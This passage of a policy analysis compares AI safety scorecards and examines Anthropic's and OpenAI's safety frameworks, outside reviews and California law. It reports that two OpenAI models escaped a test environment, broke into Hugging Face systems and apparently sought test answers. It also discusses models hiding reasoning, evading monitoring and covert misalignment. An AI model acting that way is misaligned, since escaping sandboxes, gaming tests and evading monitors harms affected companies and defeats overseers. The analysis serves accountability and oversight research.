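Anthropic also got four points because it did not make models that generate images or audio. Wang and colleagues counted the four indicators on marking AI-generated images and audio as met for any company that did not make such models. Without those points, Anthropic would have scored 77%. The rule had a larger effect on Cohere, which got four of its 13 points this way and would have scored 35% without them.

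Although the levels differ, the scorecards rank the companies in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this similarity. It is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies, where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For the eight companies that both the White House study and SaferAI scored, the squared differences in rank add up to 11.5, with tied companies sharing the average of their ranks, so the rank correlation is 1 − 69 ÷ 504, or 0.86. With the scores from the preprint, it would be 0.77. SaferAI and the Index share five companies and have a correlation of 0.90. The White House study and the Index share only four and have a correlation of 0.80, but random orderings of four companies would produce a correlation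 at least that high one time in six.

The agreement comes mostly from the top and bottom of the rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the White House and SaferAI scorecards, and Nvidia and Cohere come last among the eight shared companies. For the four in between (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), the correlation is 0.05, so knowing their order on one scorecard barely helps predict their order on the other.

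Meta, for example, slightly outscored Google on SaferAI's criteria but trailed it on the other two scorecards. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google's wording is more discretionary. AI Lab Watch, which also assessed safety research and model cards, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues regard the assessments as complementary because they measure different parts of safety practice. That is fair, but a regulator who wants to know whether Google or Meta is more serious can get either answer, depending on the scorecard.

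An observer also should not count the three scorecards as independent evidence. The Institute's staff used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the panel did its own grading. All three scorecards also favour companies that have the resources to publish a lot.

### Scores as measures of maturity

A maturity metric is a scale that rates how developed and reliable an organisation's safety practice is. For a scorecard to work as one, a company's score should rise when and only when its practice improves. Scoring from public documents makes this difficult because companies decide what to publish.

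A company that discloses nothing usually gets the same score as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without saying so. They reply that the commitments were public and prominent, that the companies say they support transparency, and that relying on companies' own disclosures is fair because each company controls its score. This is persuasive for something like a bounty for reporting flaws, which works only if people know about it, but less so for the security of model weights, where a careful company might keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues concede that full disclosure could undermine security, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three security indicators. The zeros show that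 outsiders cannot verify the promise, but they are much weaker evidence that eleven companies left their models unprotected.

Some of those companies largely do not develop models, so they had little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the security commitment seems inappropriate for such companies, but they still scored zero on it. By contrast, companies that did not make image or audio models got full credit on the commitment to mark their output. A commitment that did not apply to a company could therefore raise or lower its score.

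SaferAI's scorecard has the opposite problem, because a company can earn a high score with a promise it does not keep. xAI scored 75%, level with the best, for committing to publish risk assessments, but it had released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues cite this release as an example of poor follow-through. They chose to read only frameworks because these are formal commitments, while a model card or research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more. They accept that the method may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate companies with strong internal practices and sparse documents. They add that outsiders cannot tell which is which without independent audits. They also do not score how good a promised process is, so a company can score well with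 a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model.

The Institute considers more evidence of conduct, but it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and says it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also warns that reviewers find it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The choice of weights has little effect on large differences between companies. OpenAI would score 85% instead of 83% if each of the eight White House commitments counted equally, rather than each indicator. On SaferAI's criteria, leaving out governance would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, by 33% to 29%, move G42 from third place to fifth, and put Naver last instead of Cohere. The top two and bottom three would still be the same companies. Readers can run this sort of check because SaferAI publishes its weights and the reasoning behind all 780 scores, but they can't do so for the Index,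 because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. The Institute argues that experts who choose their own weights can emphasise what they judge most critical, though it admits that this is in tension with consistency.

Scorecards also become less informative as companies learn to write for them. SaferAI publishes a suggested improvement for every company on every criterion, and a company can add the suggested wording to its policy without changing what it does. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They also argue that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, which would make empty promises riskier. Until regulators enforce such promises, an improved score is better evidence of good faith when it comes from a promise that outsiders can check, such as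 G42's promise of a yearly outside audit.

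## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: rewritten promises and outside review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first on two of the three scorecards, but in February 2026 it dropped its promise to halt development if it could not make a model safe enough. Unlike xAI, it announced the change, gave reasons and let outsiders examine its claims about risk. The history of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, helps show whether a company can withdraw a central promise in good faith.

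### A promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and matched them with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

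Anthropic's promise to pause depended on its own tests. If the tests missed a dangerous capability, the company would not pause. Anthropic therefore committed to testing every three months and to leaving enough margin that a model that passed could be scaled up about sixfold before reaching the threshold.

In October 2024, when it issued version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short during the first year. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list in its public log of changes to the policy:

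- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the tests of autonomy that the policy named without amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that, so the disclosure is fairly good evidence that somebody at Anthropic was checking. But Anthropic also judged how serious the lapses were, and it found that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to three of them by changing the policy. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, reworded the passage about autonomy tests, and noted that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.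 The missing techniques were the only lapse for which it described a change in its practice, which was to track such gaps systematically.

### Stricter safeguards and a narrower standard

The policy first became burdensome for Anthropic on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated its stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons, though it had not established that it had.

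ASL-3 includes a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. For deployment, Anthropic's October 2024 plans described filters that would check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for suspicious patterns, and a procedure for repairing the filters after someone bypassed them. Security measures include requiring several people to approve access to the weights. Such measures cost money and use computing power, and filters block some harmless requests. A company that was stalling would have had good reason to wait for proof that the model was dangerous, so acting while the danger was still uncertain is good evidence of sincerity.

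Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very skilled staff working for a government. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so it no longer had to be able to stop either group from stealing the weights.

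Anthropic removed a requirement days before it would have applied and called this a minor revision. That description would be fair if the company had never meant to cover these people and had worded the footnote badly, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the old requirement. If it could not, it would have had to hold back Opus 4 or admit a breach. xAI exceeded its own limit and then justified the release by saying it had built the model for coding. Anthropic behaved better by amending its rule publicly and in advance, but a company that intended to launch on schedule whatever the rule required would have done the same.

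### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

By early 2026 Anthropic's test results had become less clear. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

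Version 3.0 followed on 24 February. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy no longer committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was more direct about the reasons. Gallagher quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" under the earlier policy to conclude that Anthropic's models did not have the capabilities in question. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous halt, everyone who designs or interprets a test has a reason to conclude that the model falls short. The promise to pause therefore biases the tests it depends on. But Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

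The argument is serious, and Anthropic's admission about subjective assessments makes it more credible. But it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic removed the pause, but it could have kept it and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have moved the decision away from the people under pressure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME by saying that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". If one careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies may build the same dangerous models. This reason is plausible too, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

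The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this outcome in July 2024, when they argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training advanced models takes billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who provide the resources will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. They argued that even a company founded out of concern for safety would come under pressure to behave like any other.

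If the critics are right, the pledge was weak evidence of good faith from the start. A company that can revoke a promise on its own gives up little by making it, and a pledge to pause requires no sacrifice until a model reaches the threshold. But the critics go too far if they mean that the whole policy was empty, because Anthropic did pay for the ASL-3 safeguards. Its record up to 2026 is evidence that it would spend money and accept some inconvenience to reduce risks, but not that it would give up its place among the leading developers, because it had not yet faced that choice. A regulator deciding how far to rely on a pledge should ask what is the largest sacrifice the company has made so far to keep it.

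### Goals and reports in place of a halt

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for the company's own work, and rules for regular Risk Reports and their outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's roadmap goals could serve as milestones because they are dated and public. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching its planned "moonshot" research and development projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the moonshot goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way. As of late May, the company had logged no missed goals.

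These results are weak evidence of good faith. Launching a project only begins the work, and an outsider cannot check an internal report. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met both goals, and decided that it had. A stalling company could have met them almost as easily as a sincere one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The more detailed goals that replaced the launch will be more informative if Anthropic defines them so that others can check whether it has met them.

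Anthropic kept revising the policy. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions after 3.0. In April the company clarified its threshold for automated research, which is AI doubling the rate of progress. The rate refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This threshold is probably harder to reach, because researchers could become twice as productive while a shortage of computing power held back overall progress. Anthropic maintains that it did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

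Another April revision strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A third revision, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to one that Anthropic says matches the danger more closely.

The Risk Reports estimate the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. The first is dated February 2026 and the next August 2026. The August report contains unflattering disclosures, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once let unrestricted agents reach sensitive resources without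 monitoring. Mowshowitz credits the company for disclosing these problems voluntarily. The disclosures are better evidence of good faith than the completed roadmap goals, because they embarrass the company and outsiders were unlikely to find the problems themselves.

### A thinner document for California

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary after California began requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but just before the law took effect at the start of 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new requirements, according to Gallagher.

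Gallagher found the legal document much thinner. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who adds that the document has no binding provisions on internal deployment, a company's use of its own models. This omission is serious because a model working inside the company may have access to its code, computers and next round of research.

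For about two months, Anthropic had a pledge to pause but left it out of the framework that regulators could enforce. It then dropped the pledge. This order of events suggests that the company was already unwilling to be legally bound to its most demanding promise.

The separate compliance framework could have an innocent explanation. When a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company's lawyers will advise it to write rules it is certain to keep, however sincere its safety staff may be. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both the framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. The separate framework is therefore only moderate evidence against Anthropic. It is a larger problem for the regulator because, as Gallagher points out, the framework is so easy to follow that an auditor would probably find Anthropic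 in compliance.

### What METR found in October 2026

With the pause gone, the quality of the Risk Reports matters much more. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Its October 2026 review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its misalignment case on eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without being noticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It also argues that monitoring and other barriers would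 probably prevent a catastrophe from several milder kinds of misalignment.

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter its conclusions.

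METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training, so it was relying mostly on Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. That kind of reassurance stops holding as models improve. Anthropic lists two related limitations of its case: covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

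Jurkovic and colleagues considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more damaging, because if a company's methods would produce a reassuring result whether the risk was high or low, that result is almost worthless as evidence, even if it is correct.

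The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards against harm.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting this review be published, since a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny could have vetoed it. However, a veto distorts the evidence even when it is not used, because the public sees only the reviews the company was willing to release. METR reduced this problem by disclosing the terms, which lets readers discount a favourable review, though an unfavourable one does not need discounting.

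### More access, and many redactions

METR has had more information in other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted draft, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview staff. In its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used passages missing from the public version and answers to about two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought some of the supporting claims were weak.

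One review seems to have led to corrections. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the first Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claims about the risk from automated research. METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A reviewer who can get a company to repair its argument is more useful than one who only approves or rejects it.

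Amodei went further in September 2026, pledging to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun receiving company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai's *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators near-employee access* (2026, in Japanese). This was a much better milestone than either roadmap goal, because METR could confirm whether the access was real.

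The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's evaluators used a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ending the pledge to pause has not made it easier to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

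The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate aim, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but the public still has to take much of the assessment on trust.

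Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, is uneasy about that sort of trust. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can assess the evaluators' work. Redactions limit how much of this evidence METR can publish in Anthropic's case.

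Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that social ties have not stopped it from criticising the company. The objection about revocable authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked. Continued access after a damaging review would be strong evidence of good faith, and Anthropic has so far provided some of that evidence.

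### Telling a revision from a retreat

Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, so revision by itself is not a bad sign. A revision should be judged by whether the new rule gives as much protection as the old one, and whether the reason for the change would still have been persuasive if the old rule had been no burden to follow. Doubling the interval between tests meets the second criterion fairly easily, because rushed tests can be worse. Excluding more insiders from the security standard does not meet it, at least based on what Anthropic has published.

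The timing of a rule change is useful evidence when the reason for the change is unclear. Commenting on the August Risk Report, *Anthropic Risk Report* argues that a company should meet a higher bar when it changes a rule just before an event to which the rule would apply. A sincere company may well discover a flaw then, since people read rules most carefully when they are about to use them. But a company backing away from its commitments will nearly always make its changes at that point, so the likelihood ratio falls below 1 unless the company gives a good explanation.

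The table applies these tests to four of Anthropic's changes.

| Change | Timing | Protection compared with the old rule | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests instead of three (October 2024) | After a round of tests ran three days late | Fewer tests, though perhaps better ones | Probably a revision |
| More insiders excluded from the security standard (May 2025) | Eight days before the standard applied | Weaker | Closer to a retreat |
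| Pledge to pause dropped (February 2026) | As thresholds became harder to rule out | Weaker, since a Risk Report does not stop a release | A retreat, openly explained |
| Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers (April 2026) | Two months after the rewrite | Stronger | An improvement |

Even if the February change was a retreat, Anthropic may have acted in good faith. It announced the change, and the reasons Karnofsky and Kaplan gave were unflattering enough to be believable. A company can sincerely make a promise and later find that it cannot keep it. Admitting this is more honest than declaring every new model safe to avoid a pause. But anyone who had counted on the pause loses the same protection either way.

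Anthropic's conduct without the promise is therefore better evidence than its reasons for dropping it. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Cotra notes that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety after a series of incidents. Amodei also points to costly choices such as strict biological safeguards and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these came at substantial cost but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. An outsider would need to know how long each delay lasted and what the company would otherwise have done.

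Anthropic could make future revisions easier to judge by applying the old and new rules side by side for a time. With each major model, it could state whether version 2.2 would have required a pause and let METR check the answer. This would take little extra work and would not oblige the company to stop. The retreat from the old rules would have had no practical effect until a model met the old conditions for a pause, and the first such model would show how much protection the public had lost.

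## OpenAI and California's duty to follow a published framework

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it was voluntary. Since the start of 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking this duty several times, and in November 2026 the state sued the company over a related matter. These are allegations, not findings, but OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to judge how strong some of them are.

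### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the enacted text, defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

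The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of the company's own use of its models. The company decides what to promise on each, so a framework with lax thresholds can be lawful. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. It may weaken the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

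SB 53 also forbids these companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have complied with their frameworks. It exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere belief is not enough if the company had no reasonable basis for it. An investigator can look for that basis, for example, in records of who checked a release against the framework and when.

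The good-faith exemption covers only statements, not failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. Suppose a company honestly misreads its framework, skips a test and announces that it has complied. The exemption might protect it from a penalty for the announcement, but not for the skipped test. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, could still decide not to sue because the company acted in good faith.

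Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million each, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the good-faith exemption, all to address opponents' concerns.

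Legislators also narrowed the duty to report critical safety incidents, under which developers must normally notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident now require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

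### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first OpenAI model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

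The dispute is about which safeguards the rating required. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the associated risks in one column and the required safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

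The risk column in the same row also mentions long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. According to the column, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls might undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with" this second capability.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. It had noted this in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify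 it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support. A second table in the framework lists long-range autonomy as a capability to study, and the potential response it lists is a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating were enough to require those safeguards. But OpenAI put its requirements in the safeguards column, and the autonomy condition does not appear there. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, also says that High cybersecurity triggers the misalignment safeguards, but qualifies this with "probably". The stricter reading, that a High cybersecurity rating is enough, is the more natural one, though a careful reader could have doubts.

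OpenAI's defence also depends on its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not test well. The system card acknowledges that OpenAI had no robust evaluation for this ability and relied on substitutes. A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the results. The card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found the model still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack without direction.

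OpenAI treated two uncertainties about the model in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out, and this required safeguards against misuse by customers, which OpenAI had built. But it assumed that the model lacked autonomy, although its tests could not settle the question, and this meant that OpenAI did not need safeguards that it did not have. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on those risks.

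The timing is also awkward, because OpenAI announced the narrower meaning on the day it launched the first model that the broader one would have covered. Anthropic at least amended its rule on insiders before the rule took effect, while OpenAI left its own text unchanged and reinterpreted it. If the note was only a clarification, the duty to publish and justify a material change did not apply. On the other hand, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed both the note and the weakness in its monitoring, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case without those disclosures.

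The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On the public evidence, OpenAI's claim that it complied might well qualify for the good-faith exemption, because its reading of the framework was arguable and it explained that reading openly. However, the framework's wording better supports the Midas Project's view that OpenAI did not follow it.

### A second framework and its missing tiers

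In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under California law. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for regulators and another for its own decisions. The new framework covers four categories of risk and sorts models into tiers from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous. Much of it repeats the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Nearest equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
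|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | Tier 2 closely follows High; tier 3 matches Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1 to 3 | Tier 2 matches High and tier 3 matches Critical, for biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly labelled exploratory | Only partial, through the category for AI that improves itself |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |

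In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any major model since publishing the document: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead rated them under the Preparedness Framework and put Astra at Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity.

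OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This does not answer the allegation, because OpenAI named the newer document as its framework under SB 53, and the law requires a company to comply with its framework as well as publish it.

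The framework's wording gives OpenAI a better defence than the one it offered. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. It also promised to document the results of its assessments in each model's transparency report, but did not say these would include a tier. However, the law separately requires that report to summarise the assessments made under the framework, so OpenAI should probably have published any tiers it assigned internally. If it assigned none, it would need to explain why doing so was not appropriate or practicable.

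For cyber offence, the omission makes little practical difference. The definitions of tier 3 and Critical are the same, so anyone who knows Astra's rating can work out its tier. Forlini reports that each tier carries its own mitigations, but OpenAI promises only "appropriate" ones in the document, so outsiders cannot identify any safeguard that was omitted along with the label.

The missing tier for loss of control is a more serious gap, because the Preparedness Framework has no full equivalent of this category. Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. If OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier, readers would know whether the company thought it had such a model. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, which is a weak reason not to assign one, though it might justify making the assignment provisional.

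Publishing four short entries with each model would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, so stalling seems an unlikely motive for leaving them out. More likely, the people who release models work from the Preparedness Framework, while lawyers maintain the document the state can enforce. That would fit Meyer and Rowan's description of an official structure with little connection to daily work. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI neglects safety but fairly strong evidence that nobody was checking its releases against the enforceable document.

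### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's restraint

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased system. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the models had accessed five customer datasets and had probably been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

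The incident reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which appears to meet OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. In Nolan's July 2026 article on whether OpenAI had crossed its own limits, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The episode shows that OpenAI was running models with the combination of abilities it had treated as not yet reached, though it does not show that the company was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

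Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but promised a technical report. Johnston conceded that the threshold leaves room for argument, because one version of it requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels".

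OpenAI was more forthcoming about its next model. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later it described what it had done in response to this and to the break-in, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

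- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
- A significant number of other research tasks remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.
- It had extended its monitoring, at a cost of roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because delays and computing power are expensive. It is not conclusive, because the figures are OpenAI's own and even a company with little interest in safety would have needed to secure its systems after such a public break-in, if only to limit its liability. The hold on the largest run is more telling than the emergency measures, since OpenAI was keeping it in place while it gathered evidence about how its models behaved. An outside evaluator could confirm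 the hold from records of computing use.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under its strictest security requirements, but it did not say whether those requirements were the Critical standard that its framework required it to specify first. It released Astra within about a month of the August announcement. If the new requirements were that standard, OpenAI could have published them under that name to show that it had kept its promise.

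Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, pointed out that such rules could protect OpenAI from competitors that have not yet paid for these measures, but he thought the rules might still be necessary. His worry applies mostly to a broader future law, because the duty to follow a framework already exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

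The request is only modest evidence of good faith. A company gives up little by asking for a law, particularly when it has already adopted much of what the law would require. Still, OpenAI's proposal addressed the stage of development at which its own models had escaped, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have asked for something vaguer. OpenAI's lobbying when a specific bill reaches the legislature will be more informative.

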